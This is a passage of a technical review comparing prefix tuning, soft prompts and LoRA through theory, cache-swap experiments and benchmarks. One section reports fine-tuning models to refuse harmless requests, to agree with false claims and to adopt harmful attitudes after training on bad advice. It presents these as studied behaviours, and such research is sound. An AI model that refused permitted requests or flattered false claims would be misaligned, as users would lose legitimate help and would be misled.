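One random layer can approximate any smooth function, yet a prefix could not make one trained layer sort in descending order. The difference lies in where the information comes from. With the symbols of the previous section, a head's output with a prefix is

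new output = (C·o + U) / (C + P), where U = Σᵢ exp(rᵢ)uᵢ

The prefix enters only through P and U, which depend only on the prefix and the token's own query. A long enough prefix can make them almost any function of that query. But information from the other tokens arrives only through C and o, which the frozen matrices compute. Hsu and Lai's result covers only functions of the querying token, so it doesn't apply to sorting, which depends on the other tokens.

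Wang and colleagues exploit this to construct datasets that defeat a given single layer. The inputs end in the same token, differ earlier, and require different outputs at the end. Because the last token is the same, so are its query, P and U. Let o₁ and o₂ be the original outputs for two such inputs, and a₁ and a₂ the outputs that the task requires. If C has the same value for both inputs, subtracting one equation from the other removes U and leaves

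a₁ − a₂ = (1 − α)(o₁ − o₂)

The prefix can shift both outputs by the same amount and bring them closer together, but it can't increase the difference between them or change its direction. For example, if the original outputs are (1, 3) and (3, 3), no prefix of any length can make them differ in the second coordinate. When C differs between the inputs, the prefix has slightly more freedom, but in a wide enough layer there are still targets the prefix can't reach.

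The formal theorem assumes that the query, key and value matrices have full rank, that the feed-forward network can produce the required outputs, and that the layer is wide enough compared with the set of attention outputs that would lead to them. Full rank is a mild condition, so the result doesn't depend on a badly damaged layer, as the example with the matrix of zeros does.

Wang and colleagues also compare how many trainable parameters are needed to memorise n examples with one layer. The number grows at least in proportion to n for a soft prompt and at most in proportion to n for LoRA. Because the first is a lower bound and the second an upper bound, the two methods could still need the same number.

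Their result for deeper models is also easy to overstate, because it does not rule out classification. Under certain conditions on the layers, a prompted transformer can at best fit datasets from invertible functions, in which two different inputs never share an output. This limit applies to tasks that require exactly equal output vectors for different inputs. Most classification tasks give thousands of inputs the same label, but a classifier only has to give the right label the highest score, and it can do that with a different output vector for every input.

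### Changed attention in deep models

*PrefixMemory-Tuning* attributes the weak results of prefixes to the trade-off between prefix and text rather than to fixed attention, because prefixes performed badly in deep models even though they altered attention there. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which applies only within a single layer, as *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* also notes.

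A prefix can change attention without producing the pattern a task requires. In the two-layer calculation, when every token has the same prefix share, the prefix adds a bonus to each token's attention score that is the same no matter which token is attending to it. Such a bonus can make large digits attract more attention, which would help with the first step of sorting in descending order. It isn't enough for counting, where a 3 has to attend to the other 3s and a 5 to the other 5s, because the score must depend on whether the two digits match. Unequal prefix shares and further layers allow more complicated effects, so the calculation proves nothing about a full-size model. Still, the attention maps in *PrefixMemory-Tuning* only show that attention changed. A better test would use a deep language model and a task whose required attention pattern is known.

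### New value directions

Gupta and colleagues prove that a prefix can be more expressive than LoRA, which seems to contradict Petrov and colleagues. The theorem by Gupta and colleagues is about the values in one attention layer for one text. The text's own values span certain directions. A method adds a new direction if it supplies values with a component at right angles to all of them.

LoRA adds a correction Δ of rank r to the value matrix, so the values change by XΔ, where X is the matrix of the text's token vectors. The rank of a product can't exceed that of either factor, so LoRA can add at most min(t, r) new directions, where t is the rank of X (the number of independent directions among the token vectors). Gupta and colleagues call this limit a "carrier bottleneck", because the correction reaches the output only through the text. A prefix of m vectors can add up to m new directions,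 since its values are free parameters. (Their proposition for prefixes is a misprinted copy of the one for LoRA, but the remark after it gives the bound m.) If the layer has enough unused directions, a prefix can add more than LoRA when m exceeds min(t, r).

If a text's 100 token vectors are all independent, LoRA can add 8 directions at rank 8 and 64 at rank 64, while a prefix of 20 vectors can add 20. If the text has only five tokens, LoRA can add at most five directions at any rank. In a layer of width 1,024, rank-8 corrections to two matrices take up as much storage as 16 prefix positions. With that much storage, the prefix can add twice as many directions as LoRA when the text is long, and more than twice as many when it is very short.

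Gupta and colleagues illustrate the theorem with the two-class example from the previous section, in which all token vectors lie on one line and a prefix of two vectors supplies two new directions. LoRA on the query and key matrices fails because it only changes the attention weights on the existing values. LoRA on the value matrix fails at any rank because XΔ has rank at most one. A full-rank update could replace the entire value matrix, so even full fine-tuning of this layer's attention matrices would not help.

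The example shows that Petrov and colleagues go too far when they call prefixes "strictly less expressive" than full fine-tuning, at least for an attention layer on its own, where each method can do things the other cannot. In a complete transformer, full fine-tuning can also change the feed-forward networks, which could separate the two classes.

This is consistent with the claim about attention patterns, because that theorem limits the ratios between attention weights, while the other counts directions. In the two-class example, each token's query already contains its class, so no information is needed from the rest of the text. In the counting task, adding even a hundred new values would not change the ratio in which a 3 in the first layer divides its attention between another 3 and a 5.

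Gupta and colleagues use the theorem to explain why their prefixes did well on reasoning benchmarks, but the bottleneck from short texts is unlikely to be the main reason. They point out that a model adds tokens to its context when it writes out its reasoning, which can raise t. After a few thousand tokens, t may be well above the highest LoRA rank they tried (128). The only limit would then be r, which the user can increase.

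### A prompt as evidence about the task

Instead of attention, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, start from what a model learns in pretraining. Suppose that each training sequence comes from one of many tasks and the model has to predict the next token without being told which. If the model is flexible enough and training succeeds, its predictions approach those of an ideal Bayesian predictor:

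p(next token | sequence) = Σ p(next token | sequence, task) · p(task | sequence)

where the sum runs over all tasks in pretraining. The predictor keeps a probability for each task and updates it with every token. A prompt acts as additional evidence at the start.

According to this account, a long enough prompt can make the predictor settle on one particular task if pretraining gave that task some probability. Prompting usually fails for a mixture of tasks, because more evidence tends to concentrate the probability on one task. It also usually fails for a "substantially" new task, one that requires behavior unlike that of any predictor learned in pretraining.

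Suppose, for example, that each pretraining sequence consists of flips of a new coin, whose probability of heads is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. After h heads in n flips, the best estimate of the probability that the next flip is heads is (h + 1)/(n + 2), known as Laplace's rule. A prompt made of flips adds to these counts. If the target coin lands heads 20% of the time, a prompt of one head and five tails gives a prediction of 2/8 = 0.25. A longer prompt with 20% heads would bring the prediction closer to 0.2, and later flips would hardly change it.

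Suppose the target is now a mixture of two coins, one with a 20% chance of heads and the other with 80%, each used for half of the sequences. After six heads and four tails, the 80% coin is 16 times as likely as the other, so the right prediction for heads is 13/17, or about 0.76. Laplace's rule gives 7/12, or about 0.58, because it also gives weight to coins that are nearly fair. Adding a balanced prompt of three heads and three tails makes the prediction worse, lowering it to 10/18, or about 0.56. An unbalanced prompt would favor one of the two coins, and no sequence of flips can rule out every coin except these two.

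Genewein and colleagues tested the theory with a one-layer Transformer and an LSTM, an older network that reads a sequence step by step. They pretrained both on sequences of 100 flips from coins of every bias, then adapted them to each target with sequences of 50 flips. Every prompt had six positions. They tried all 64 sequences of real flips and three kinds of learned vectors, including soft prompts in the sense used here. They call all of these methods "prefix-tuning", but none learns keys and values directly. For comparison, they also trained all the weights, only the input and output layers, or, in the Transformer, LoRA corrections of rank 4.

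For the single coin, soft prompts reached the best possible performance in both networks. No other kind of prompt did, not even the best of the 64 real sequences. Most methods that changed weights also did very well. For the mixture of two coins, soft prompts improved the predictions but did not reach the optimum, and extending them to 25 vectors made no real difference. Full fine-tuning reached the optimum in both networks, and LoRA reached it in the Transformer.

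A missing attention pattern can't easily explain this failure. For both the pretraining coins and the mixture, the best prediction depends only on the counts of heads and tails so far, so the model needs the same information from the text in each case but must turn those counts into a prediction differently. The experiment therefore adds a limit that Petrov and colleagues did not consider.

The theory covers only prompts made of real tokens. Soft prompts can put the model into internal states that no text would produce, and Genewein and colleagues say that how far this can go is unclear. They also trained soft prompts for a Transformer with random weights, which had learned nothing about coins. With these prompts, it came close to the best possible predictions for the mixture, though its performance deteriorated quickly beyond the 50 flips used in training. The same method had very little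 effect on an untrained LSTM. Like Hsu and Lai's theorem, the Transformer result shows that a soft prompt can do more than select from what a model learned in pretraining.

The sorting experiments are also in tension with the account of Genewein and colleagues, who cite Petrov and colleagues in support of it. Sorting up and then adding one was not among the four pretraining tasks, and its answers generally differ from those of all four. An ideal Bayesian predictor with only those four tasks would give it zero probability, yet a prefix reached 93%. A real network computes its answer in steps, and a prefix in each of 40 layers can apparently influence these steps separately. How much a prefix can teach therefore depends on what counts as "substantially" new, which Genewein and colleagues concede is hard to determine for large language models.

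### Swapping caches between models

Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, tested whether the change that fine-tuning makes to a pretrained language model lies in the key-value cache or in the weights that generate the answer. They trained LoRA corrections for 12 tasks on each of three models (Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B). They then had the original model write answers using the tuned model's cache, and the tuned model write answers using the original model's cache. In the mildest version, they swapped the cache for all prompt tokens except the last. In the strongest, they also replaced the cache entries of each answer token after the model had produced it.

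The twelve tasks fall into three groups. Four are response conventions: answering in German, writing without capital letters, refusing harmless requests, and reasoning step by step even when told not to. Four are dispositions: agreeing with false claims about geography, and the three harmful attitudes that emerge after training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips. The remaining four are capabilities: extracting records in JSON format, converting requests into a formal tree structure, and transcribing the pronunciation of Georgian and of Hungarian words.

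The original models adopted the tuned models' conventions when they used the tuned cache, and the tuned models mostly lost them when they used the original cache. The main exceptions were lowercase writing on Qwen2.5, which transferred only about halfway in either direction, and step-by-step reasoning on Llama, which the tuned model kept even with the original cache. Dispositions also transferred substantially, although some required larger cache swaps. For example, after training on bad medical advice, Qwen2.5 gave harmful answers 7.2% of the time. The original model never did so on its own, but did so 4.8% of the time with the full tuned cache.

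Capabilities depended mostly on the weights. With the tuned models' cache of the prompt, the original models still could not extract records or build the trees, and the cache helped only partly with pronunciation. The tuned models largely kept their capabilities when they used the original models' cache. In the strongest swap, however, they did worse on the two structured tasks, and between 17% and 41% of their answers on the tree task ended up repeating endlessly.

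How much the tuned model depends on its cache varies with the training. When Loos and Eberle raised the learning rate for the German task on Qwen2.5 from 0.00001 to 0.0001, the share of German answers that the model kept without the tuned cache rose from about zero to 64%. But at the higher rate, the original model still gave no correct answers on either structured task when it was given the tuned cache.

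The division broadly matches what Petrov and colleagues would expect. A plain written instruction can also produce any of the conventions, so the original models were clearly already capable of those behaviors. Most of the cache's effect came from a few positions, especially the fixed tokens that mark the parts of a conversation. Loos and Eberle suggest that in these cases LoRA works much like a learned steering signal written into the cache.

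A swapped cache differs from a trained prefix in two ways. It replaces the keys and values of the text itself, so it can change the attention ratios between tokens, which a prefix in the same layer cannot do. It also comes from the tuned model and was not optimised to make the original model perform the task, so its failure to carry a capability doesn't mean that no cache could. Loos and Eberle make this point, citing the prefixes that Gupta and colleagues trained for reasoning. Training a prefix on the tree task for the same three original models would test this directly.

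## How do prefixes compare with weight updates on the task they were trained for?

A weight update can do things that a prefix cannot, but many practical tasks may not require them. Experiments on single tasks give conflicting results. In early experiments, prefixes and soft prompts performed about as well as full fine-tuning. In one recent paper on larger models, prefixes performed far worse than LoRA, and in another they performed slightly better.

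### Results from 2021

Li and Liang compared prefixes with full fine-tuning on three datasets for turning tables or lists of facts into sentences. E2E has roughly 50,000 examples about restaurants, WebNLG has 22,000 on a range of topics, and DART has 82,000. The BLEU scores below measure, on a scale from 0 to 100, how many short word sequences the output shares with human-written versions.

| Model and method | E2E | WebNLG, familiar topics | WebNLG, new topics | DART |
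|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium, full fine-tuning | 68.2 | 64.2 | 27.7 | 46.2 |
| GPT-2 Medium, prefix | 69.7 | 62.9 | 45.6 | 46.4 |
| GPT-2 Large, full fine-tuning | 68.5 | 65.3 | 43.1 | 47.0 |
| GPT-2 Large, prefix | 70.3 | 63.4 | 47.7 | 46.7 |

Leaving aside the new topics, the two methods are always within two points of each other. Prefixes did slightly worse than full fine-tuning at summarising news articles with BART. On ROUGE-L, another measure of overlap with a human-written text, full fine-tuning scored 37.25, a prefix with 2% as many parameters as the model scored 36.05, and one with 0.1% scored 35.05. Li and Liang point out that the articles are on average 17 times as long as the tables, the dataset is larger and the task may be harder. A longer input also dilutes a prefix of fixed length, which fits their finding that the best length was about 200 vectors for summaries and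 10 for tables.

Li and Liang compared prefixes with full fine-tuning on small training sets of 50 to 500 examples, averaging the results of ten models for each size. Prefixes scored 2.9 BLEU points higher on average, and the gap narrowed as the training sets grew.

Soft prompts were much weaker on these small models. With ten learned vectors at the input of GPT-2 Medium, the E2E score was 62.2, compared with 69.7 for a prefix, and twenty vectors did no better. Lester and colleagues trained soft prompts of 100 vectors for T5 models with between 77 million and 11 billion weights, one prompt for each of the eight SuperGLUE tasks. The gap to full fine-tuning narrowed as the models grew, and at 11 billion weights the soft prompts matched even the model fine-tuned on all the tasks together. At that size, a single learned vector gave strong results.

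Prompt tuning also depended on how the frozen model had been pretrained. T5 was originally pretrained to fill gaps in a text, with special markers in both input and output. Lester and colleagues therefore trained it for another 100,000 steps on continuing ordinary text before they froze it. Without this step, the mid-sized models never learned to produce a valid label on many tasks and scored 0%. Full fine-tuning can easily change such output habits, but a soft prompt has to overcome them without changing the weights.

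### New topics and domains

The biggest difference in the table is on WebNLG's new topics. The domain changes but the task stays the same, because the model must still turn facts into sentences. The result shows how well a learned task carries over to new topics, but not whether learning one task helps with another.

Even as a test of robustness, the WebNLG result depends heavily on one weak baseline, fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium. On new topics, the prefix beats fine-tuning by 17.9 points with GPT-2 Medium but by only 4.6 with GPT-2 Large. Adapters, which also leave the original weights frozen, scored 48.3 on the same topics with GPT-2 Medium, slightly above the prefix. Li and Liang conclude that preserving the pretrained weights helps, but they don't establish why. In their summarisation experiments, the prefix led by 1.3 ROUGE-L points when trained on news and tested on sports, and by 0.3 when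 tested on other kinds of news.

Lester and colleagues found a similarly uneven benefit for soft prompts. After training on questions about Wikipedia passages, the soft prompt and the fully fine-tuned model had almost the same F1 on that dataset, 94.8 and 94.9. F1 gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the correct one. On six other question-answering datasets, the soft prompt was ahead by 2.0 points on average. This lead came entirely from questions about school textbooks, where the soft prompt scored 66.8 and the fine-tuned model scored 54.3. On the other five datasets, the soft prompt was behind by 0.1 points on average.

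Lester and colleagues report that soft prompts gain more over full fine-tuning where the domain differs more from Wikipedia. Textbooks and biomedical articles fit this pattern, but films do not, because the soft prompt scored 1.2 points lower on questions about them. In paraphrase detection, a prompt trained on Quora questions reached 76.3% accuracy on news sentences, compared with 73.1% for full fine-tuning. A prompt trained on news sentences and tested on Quora questions had 0.5 points higher accuracy than full fine-tuning but 1.2 points lower F1.

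### Moving the prefix out of the softmax

LoRA has since become the standard method. Hugging Face's *Beyond LoRA* (2026) found that 98.4% of the 20,834 model descriptions on the company's site that name exactly one method of this kind name LoRA. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* compares LoRA with prefixes on newer models, and attributes the weak results of prefixes to the way they compete with the text for attention weight in the softmax.

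Its main experiments use LLaMA-2 7B Chat and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on three tasks. The models label the emotion in Reddit comments (28 labels), sort Wikipedia abstracts into 14 classes, and answer questions about dates with six answer options. Each training set has one example per label, so it contains between 6 and 28 examples. The figures are accuracies in percent, averaged over five training sets. The last column shows the paper's own method.

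| Task and model | Prefix, 32 vectors | LoRA | Full fine-tuning | Prefix moved outside the softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions, LLaMA-2 | 5.6 | 36.2 | 32.7 | 45.2 |
| Emotions, Qwen2.5 | 21.2 | 26.8 | 37.8 | 37.3 |
| Abstracts, LLaMA-2 | 61.3 | 90.1 | 92.6 | 92.7 |
| Abstracts, Qwen2.5 | 82.0 | 89.5 | 94.4 | 96.9 |
| Dates, LLaMA-2 | 21.3 | 67.4 | 38.8 | 71.2 |
| Dates, Qwen2.5 | 52.0 | 61.4 | 67.4 | 76.6 |

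Ordinary prefixes trail LoRA by 35 points on average with LLaMA-2, but by only 7.5 with Qwen2.5. On two of the LLaMA-2 tasks they barely beat random guessing, which would give 3.6% on emotions and 16.7% on dates. (The paper describes its LoRA baseline as rank 64, but the scores match those it lists elsewhere for rank 32.)

The redesign starts from the formula for a head with a prefix, (1 − α)·o + Σᵢ aᵢuᵢ. It first replaces the prefix share α with a constant, so that the balance between prefix and text no longer depends on length. It then replaces the attention over the prefix with a simpler learned function of the query, and drops the constant because training can absorb it. This leaves

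new output = o + φ(q)ᵀM

where M is a trained matrix. The function φ leaves each positive entry of the query unchanged and turns a negative entry x into eˣ − 1. For a query of (1, −1), for example, φ(q) is (1, −0.63), so the head adds the first row of M minus 0.63 times the second. The text keeps its full weight, and the addition doesn't fade as the text grows. Setting M to zero leaves the head exactly as it was, which an ordinary prefix cannot do. But the addition still depends only on the token's own query, so within a layer it can't change how attention divides among the tokens of the text.

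The new method beats LoRA in all six comparisons, by 8.1 points on average. The redesign changes the size and form of the learned part as well as its position, so this result doesn't prove the explanation. In LLaMA-2 7B, the new method trains 16.9 million parameters, while a prefix of 32 vectors has 2 × 32 × 32 × 4,096, or about 8.4 million. In Qwen2.5-3B, where groups of query heads share their keys and values, the new method trains 9.5 million and the prefix has about 0.6 million.

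A better test would remove the competition for attention between prefix and text and keep everything else the same. LLaMA-Adapter (2023) comes close. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* explains that the method applies separate softmaxes to the text and the prefix, then multiplies the prefix's part by a learned gate before adding it. This leaves the text's attention weights unchanged. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* does not include LLaMA-Adapter as a baseline.

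The paper uses the same similarity measure to compare the other methods' internal vectors with the original model's. The similarity is 0.998 for LoRA and 0.943 for the new method, compared with 0.824 for the prefix of 32 vectors. The paper suggests that the prefix's large shift partly explains its poor results. But the new method changes the vectors more than LoRA does and is still more accurate, so a large change is not harmful in itself.

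The paper also tests the models trained on each of the three tasks on sorting bank customers' messages into 77 categories, without further training. This task is formally held out, but the prompt lists all the categories, so the original model could already attempt it. The test may therefore mostly measure how much of that ability survives training. The new method was usually at or near the best available trade-off between accuracy on the training task and on the bank messages.

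The new method also beats LoRA in larger experiments, but these don't include ordinary prefixes. After training on 50,000 critiques of mathematical solutions, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 62.5% on the Minerva-Math benchmark with the new method and 23.9% with LoRA. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, it solved seven of the 30 problems (23.3%) with the new method and five (16.7%) with LoRA. These results support the new method, but they cannot show that competition in the softmax was what limited ordinary prefixes.

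### Prefixes trained to reason

Gupta and colleagues used ordinary prefixes and got much better results. They trained LLaMA-2 7B on MetaMathQA, about 400,000 mathematics problems with worked solutions, and tested it on GSM8K and on MATH, which has harder, competition-style problems. They also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on long written-out reasoning and tested it on AIME and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. For Qwen, they kept only training examples with at most 4,096 tokens of reasoning, and during testing they forced the model to answer when it reached that limit.

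On GPQA-Diamond, the prefix scored 41.92% (83 of 198 questions), higher than both LoRA and full fine-tuning. The standard error of this score is √(0.419 × 0.581 / 198), or about 3.5 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 49%.

Gupta and colleagues report an improvement of about 11% over full fine-tuning but don't say whether they mean percentage points or a relative gain. If they mean points, full fine-tuning scored about 31%, and the gap is a little over two standard errors of the difference. If the gain is relative, full fine-tuning scored about 38%, and the gap is only four points, less than one standard error. These standard errors treat the two scores as independent, but both methods answered the same questions, so comparing them question by question would probably be more precise. The lead over full fine-tuning may be real, but one benchmark of this size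 cannot establish it.

The prefix also produced answers 34% shorter than full fine-tuning did. LoRA's answers were shorter still, but less accurate. Gupta and colleagues suggest that a prefix stores the procedure in the cache, so the model doesn't have to write it out. The token limit could also affect accuracy, because a model that writes longer answers is more likely to reach the limit and have to guess. If so, a higher limit might reduce the prefix's advantage.

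On AIME, no method improved on the original model's score of about 13%. The prefix matched that score, while the methods that change weights scored about 10%. Each year's competition has 30 problems, so the difference is about one problem per year. Gupta and colleagues think the training examples were too short to teach the extended reasoning these problems require.

The prefix beat LoRA on GSM8K and MATH, but the paper claims a win over full fine-tuning only on GPQA-Diamond. On GSM8K, the prefix scored 44.8 points higher than the best result from worked examples in the context, and used 90% less computation to produce its answers. It needed 59% less training data and 46% fewer stored parameters than LoRA to reach 50% on GSM8K, though the parameter count excludes the auxiliary network used in training.

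Full fine-tuning on MetaMathQA also made LLaMA-2 worse at general knowledge and common-sense questions. Gupta and colleagues did not run these tests on prefixes or LoRA because removing either one restores the original model exactly. The tests therefore don't show how well the model handles other tasks while the prefix is in place, which matters when someone uses a prefix on a task it was not trained for.

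### Why the two papers disagree

The base models probably don't explain the difference between the two papers' results. Both papers use LLaMA-2 7B, one in its chat version, and models from the Qwen2.5 family. Competition in the softmax can't fully explain the difference either. Gupta and colleagues kept their prefixes inside the softmax, and their best result against full fine-tuning came on a benchmark with long answers, where dilution should do the most harm.

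However, they tried different prefix lengths, up to at least 512 vectors, and reported the best. If all attention scores are equal and the input has 4,096 tokens, a prefix of 512 vectors gets 11% of the attention and a prefix of 32 gets 0.8%. This difference could matter a lot for long reasoning, but it is less likely to explain the classification results in *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, because those inputs are short and 32 vectors already get a substantial share.

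The amount of data may matter more in combination with the prefix's starting values. Given Li and Liang's results, small training sets alone should not put prefixes at a disadvantage, although their smallest sets had 50 examples, not six. But random starting values do the most harm when data are scarce. Gupta and colleagues found that starting from text improved accuracy at every prefix size, even with all of MetaMathQA. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* does not describe starting from text. Its training runs for 4,000 steps with two examples per step, so it passes over the six examples about dates more than a thousand times.

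The auxiliary network and the learning rate could also contribute. Gupta and colleagues found that the network improved accuracy at every prefix size, and most for small prefixes. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* uses a learning rate of 0.00002 throughout, while Gupta and colleagues used 0.001, fifty times as high, for prefixes on the long reasoning data. They also used 0.00002 on MetaMathQA, which complicates the comparison. But each of the network's weights affects many entries of the prefix, so small steps may move the prefix much further than they would without the network.

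That low learning rate may also have left the LoRA baseline undertrained in the experiments behind the claims about data and storage. Gupta and colleagues trained LoRA at 0.00002 on MetaMathQA, compared with 0.001 on the reasoning data. They also describe the baseline inconsistently. According to the main text, LoRA corrected only the key and value matrices. According to the appendix, they tried several placements, including the feed-forward layers, and reported the best. If the main text is right, the baseline lacked the feed-forward corrections that let LoRA learn to count in Petrov and colleagues' experiments.

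Such choices can change LoRA's score by several points. Hugging Face trained Llama-3.2-3B on MetaMathQA and tested it on GSM8K, the datasets that Gupta and colleagues used. Standard LoRA scored 48.1%, and a version that differs only in how it scales the weight update scored 53.2%. A five-point difference in the baseline could greatly change how much data or storage LoRA needs to reach 50%. Hugging Face also warns that researchers may put less effort into tuning baselines than into tuning their own method, and it mentions a study in which LoRA matched supposedly better methods once its learning rate was tuned. The article gives no score for prefix tuning.

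The experiments suggest that ordinary prefixes can compete with LoRA on fairly recent models, but the evidence that they are better is weak. Prefixes also seem to need more careful training than LoRA, so a prefix that fails on a new task in a transfer experiment may never have learned its original task well.

### Independent comparisons

Prefix tuning can perform badly with standard settings. *PEFT-Bench* (Belanec, Pecher and colleagues, 2025), whose researchers had no prefix method of their own to promote, tested seven methods on LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct with 27 datasets covering language understanding, mathematics and programming. It used prefixes of 32 vectors with an auxiliary network, and a learning rate of 0.00005 for all methods. The reported average score was 45.9 for prefix tuning and 80.1 for LoRA, though the individual scores listed average about 42 and 78. Without fine-tuning, the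 model averages about 57 on the same list, so prefix tuning made it worse overall.

The prefix did much worse on some tasks than on others. On QNLI, where the model judges whether a sentence answers a question, the prefix scored 92.1 and LoRA 96.1. On SVAMP, a set of simple word problems, they scored 85.7 and 88.0. But on COPA, which asks for the more plausible cause or effect of an event, the score dropped from 73.8 without training to 7.5 with a prefix. Limited expressiveness does not explain this drop, because a prefix can leave the model almost unchanged if its keys get very low attention scores. Belanec and colleagues report that scores of zero mostly came from models that always predicted the same label, and they expect tuning the settings for each dataset to help.

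Their GSM8K results also differ sharply from those of Gupta and colleagues. LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct solved 79.2% of the problems before this training, 69.1% after LoRA and 37.8% after prefix tuning. It was already good at the task, so it had more ability to lose than LLaMA-2. These prefixes also had an auxiliary network, so the network alone cannot explain why the prefixes of Gupta and colleagues succeeded.

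*Program-as-Weights* (2026) avoids the difficulty of training a new prefix for every task by training a "compiler" model that produces either a prefix or a LoRA correction for another, frozen model. With the same amount of training computation, generated prefixes gave exactly the right output 50.4% of the time on the FuzzyBench benchmark. LoRA corrections of the same stored size reached 56.5%, and larger ones, at rank 64, reached 65.7%. Prompting without a compiler reached 9.8%. At equal size, LoRA led by about six points, far less than in *PEFT-Bench*. This fits the view that training problems cause much of the gap in *PEFT-Bench*, although the tasks and models also differ.

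## When does a prompt trained on some tasks make another task easier to learn?

If prompts often fail because they are hard to train, starting from a prompt already trained on another task could help. The prompt is then trained further on the target task. The main experiments use soft prompts rather than key-value prefixes, and most use T5-base, a model with 220 million weights.

### Starting from another task's prompt

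*SPoT* (Vu, Lester and colleagues, 2021) trains a soft prompt of 100 vectors on one or more source tasks, then copies it and continues training the copy on the target task. In the main experiment, the source is a mixture of the eight GLUE tasks and the targets are the eight SuperGLUE tasks. For comparison, the paper also trains all of T5's weights on the same GLUE mixture, then fine-tunes a separate copy of the model on each target. The table shows average SuperGLUE scores.

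| Weights in T5 | Prompt tuning | Source prompt, then target prompt | Full fine-tuning | Multi-task fine-tuning, then full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 59.8 | 64.5 | 62.8 | 64.6 |
| 220 million | 63.1 | 73.2 | 73.7 | 79.2 |
| 770 million | 74.5 | 82.7 | 81.3 | 84.5 |
| 3 billion | 79.2 | 88.7 | 83.1 | 88.0 |
| 11 billion | 88.8 | 91.2 | 89.9 | 90.1 |

The source prompt helped at every model size. It did slightly better than multi-task fine-tuning in the two largest models, but 6 points worse in the model with 220 million weights.

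Longer training explains part of the gain over ordinary prompt tuning. At 220 million weights, the ordinary prompts in the table were trained for 30,000 steps, while the transferred ones were trained for 262,144 in each stage. With 262,144 steps, ordinary prompt tuning reached 66.6, so transfer accounts for 6.6 of the 10.1 points. One of the eight targets, RTE, is also a GLUE task, so it was not new.

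### Which source tasks help

The choice of source tasks mattered more than their number. T5-base averaged 72.6 on SuperGLUE when its prompt was first trained on MNLI alone, almost as high as with all of GLUE. In MNLI, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Training first on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia, gave 72.0. Three translation datasets gave 65.3 and six commonsense datasets gave 64.0, both worse than no transfer. Mixing all 55 labelled datasets with ordinary web text gave only 67.9, even though the mixture included MNLI and SQuAD.

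Vu and colleagues studied transfer between individual pairs of tasks. They trained a prompt on each of 16 source tasks, then used each prompt as the starting point for training on 10 target tasks that had fewer than 10,000 training examples each. Scores are averages of three runs.

| Target task | Training examples | Ordinary start | Best source | Worst source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB (does a statement follow from a text?) | 250 | 92.7 | 97.0 (MNLI) | 74.1 (ReCoRD) |
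| COPA (causes and effects) | 400 | 56.7 | 69.3 (MNLI) | 54.3 (web text) |
| WSC (what does a pronoun refer to?) | 554 | 71.5 | 77.2 (ReCoRD) | 68.0 (web text) |
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 2,000 | 68.7 | 74.7 (MNLI) | 63.9 (HellaSwag) |
| WiC (is a word used in the same sense?) | 5,000 | 63.6 | 70.2 (CxC) | 60.1 (HellaSwag) |
| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | 9,000 | 52.9 | 55.6 (QQP) | 32.7 (HellaSwag) |

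ReCoRD, a reading-comprehension task based on news articles, was the best source for WSC and the worst for CB. HellaSwag, which tests common sense, was the worst source for several targets. Its average on CoLA is low partly because the three runs differed widely, with a standard deviation of 23.6 points, so one may have failed altogether.

Vu and colleagues emphasise that many tasks can benefit each other, but their full results are more mixed. The source prompt raised the average score in 93 of the 160 pairs, lowered it in 60 and left it unchanged in 7, and many of these changes are within the variation between runs. On CB, 14 of the 16 sources lowered the score. The mean over all 160 pairs is 74.7, the same as without transfer, so picking a source prompt at random would not have helped on average. Picking the best of all 48 source prompts (three per task) for each target gives 80.7. That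 figure is somewhat too high, because the best prompts were chosen using the same noisy scores that are reported.

In *On Transferability of Prompt Tuning for Natural Language Processing*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2021) focused more on training time, since prompt tuning can need many more steps than full fine-tuning. For each of 17 tasks, they started training from whichever other task's prompt scored best on it without further training. In the 11-billion-weight T5, this raised the final score on 13 tasks and lowered it on 4. Training typically converged about twice as fast, and on a few tasks 25 to 50 times as fast. In RoBERTa-large, which can do only 13 of the tasks, scores rose on 7, fell on 3 and stayed the same on 3, and training was hardly faster.

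### Can similarity between prompts predict transfer?

Trying every source prompt takes a lot of compute, so both groups looked for a measure that identifies good ones in advance. Vu and colleagues train a prompt on the target task for 10,000 steps, average its vectors, and compute the cosine similarity between that average and each source prompt's average. Related tasks are close together under this measure, with separate clusters for sentiment, question answering and paraphrase detection.

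Vu and colleagues found a significant correlation between task similarity and successful transfer on only four of the ten targets (STS-B, CB, WSC and RTE), although *A Survey on Prompt Tuning* summarises the result as a strong correlation. On BoolQ, one MNLI prompt reduced errors by 19% even though its similarity to the target was only 0.4.

Choosing a source prompt by similarity still beats choosing at random. Starting from the most similar prompt, as measured by comparing the prompts' vectors pair by pair, gave an average score of 76.7. Training from each of the three most similar prompts and keeping the best result raised the average to 77.5, and trying fifteen raised it to 80.0. Always starting from the MNLI prompt is much simpler and averaged 78.6 over the ten target tasks, better than trying the three most similar prompts. The choice of MNLI benefits from hindsight, but earlier work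 on fine-tuning had already identified it as a good source.

Su and colleagues compare prompts by which hidden units they activate in the frozen model. They run the model on each prompt without any input text and record which hidden units of the feed-forward networks in the top three layers have positive values. The overlap between two prompts is the number of units that both activate, divided by √(n₁n₂), where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers each activates. If each activates 1,000 units and 600 are the same, the overlap is 0.6.

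This overlap predicted transfer slightly better than the similarity of the vectors did. Its rank correlation with transfer was 0.50 in RoBERTa-large, against 0.45 for vector similarity, and 0.37 against 0.34 in the largest T5. Su and colleagues suspect that bigger models have many redundant units, so two prompts can have the same effect by activating different units. The T5 correlation for overlap rose to 0.46 when they counted only units activated by each of three separately trained prompts for a task. Transfer here means the source prompt's score on the target task without further training, which may differ from its value as a starting point for training.

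### Moving a prompt to another model

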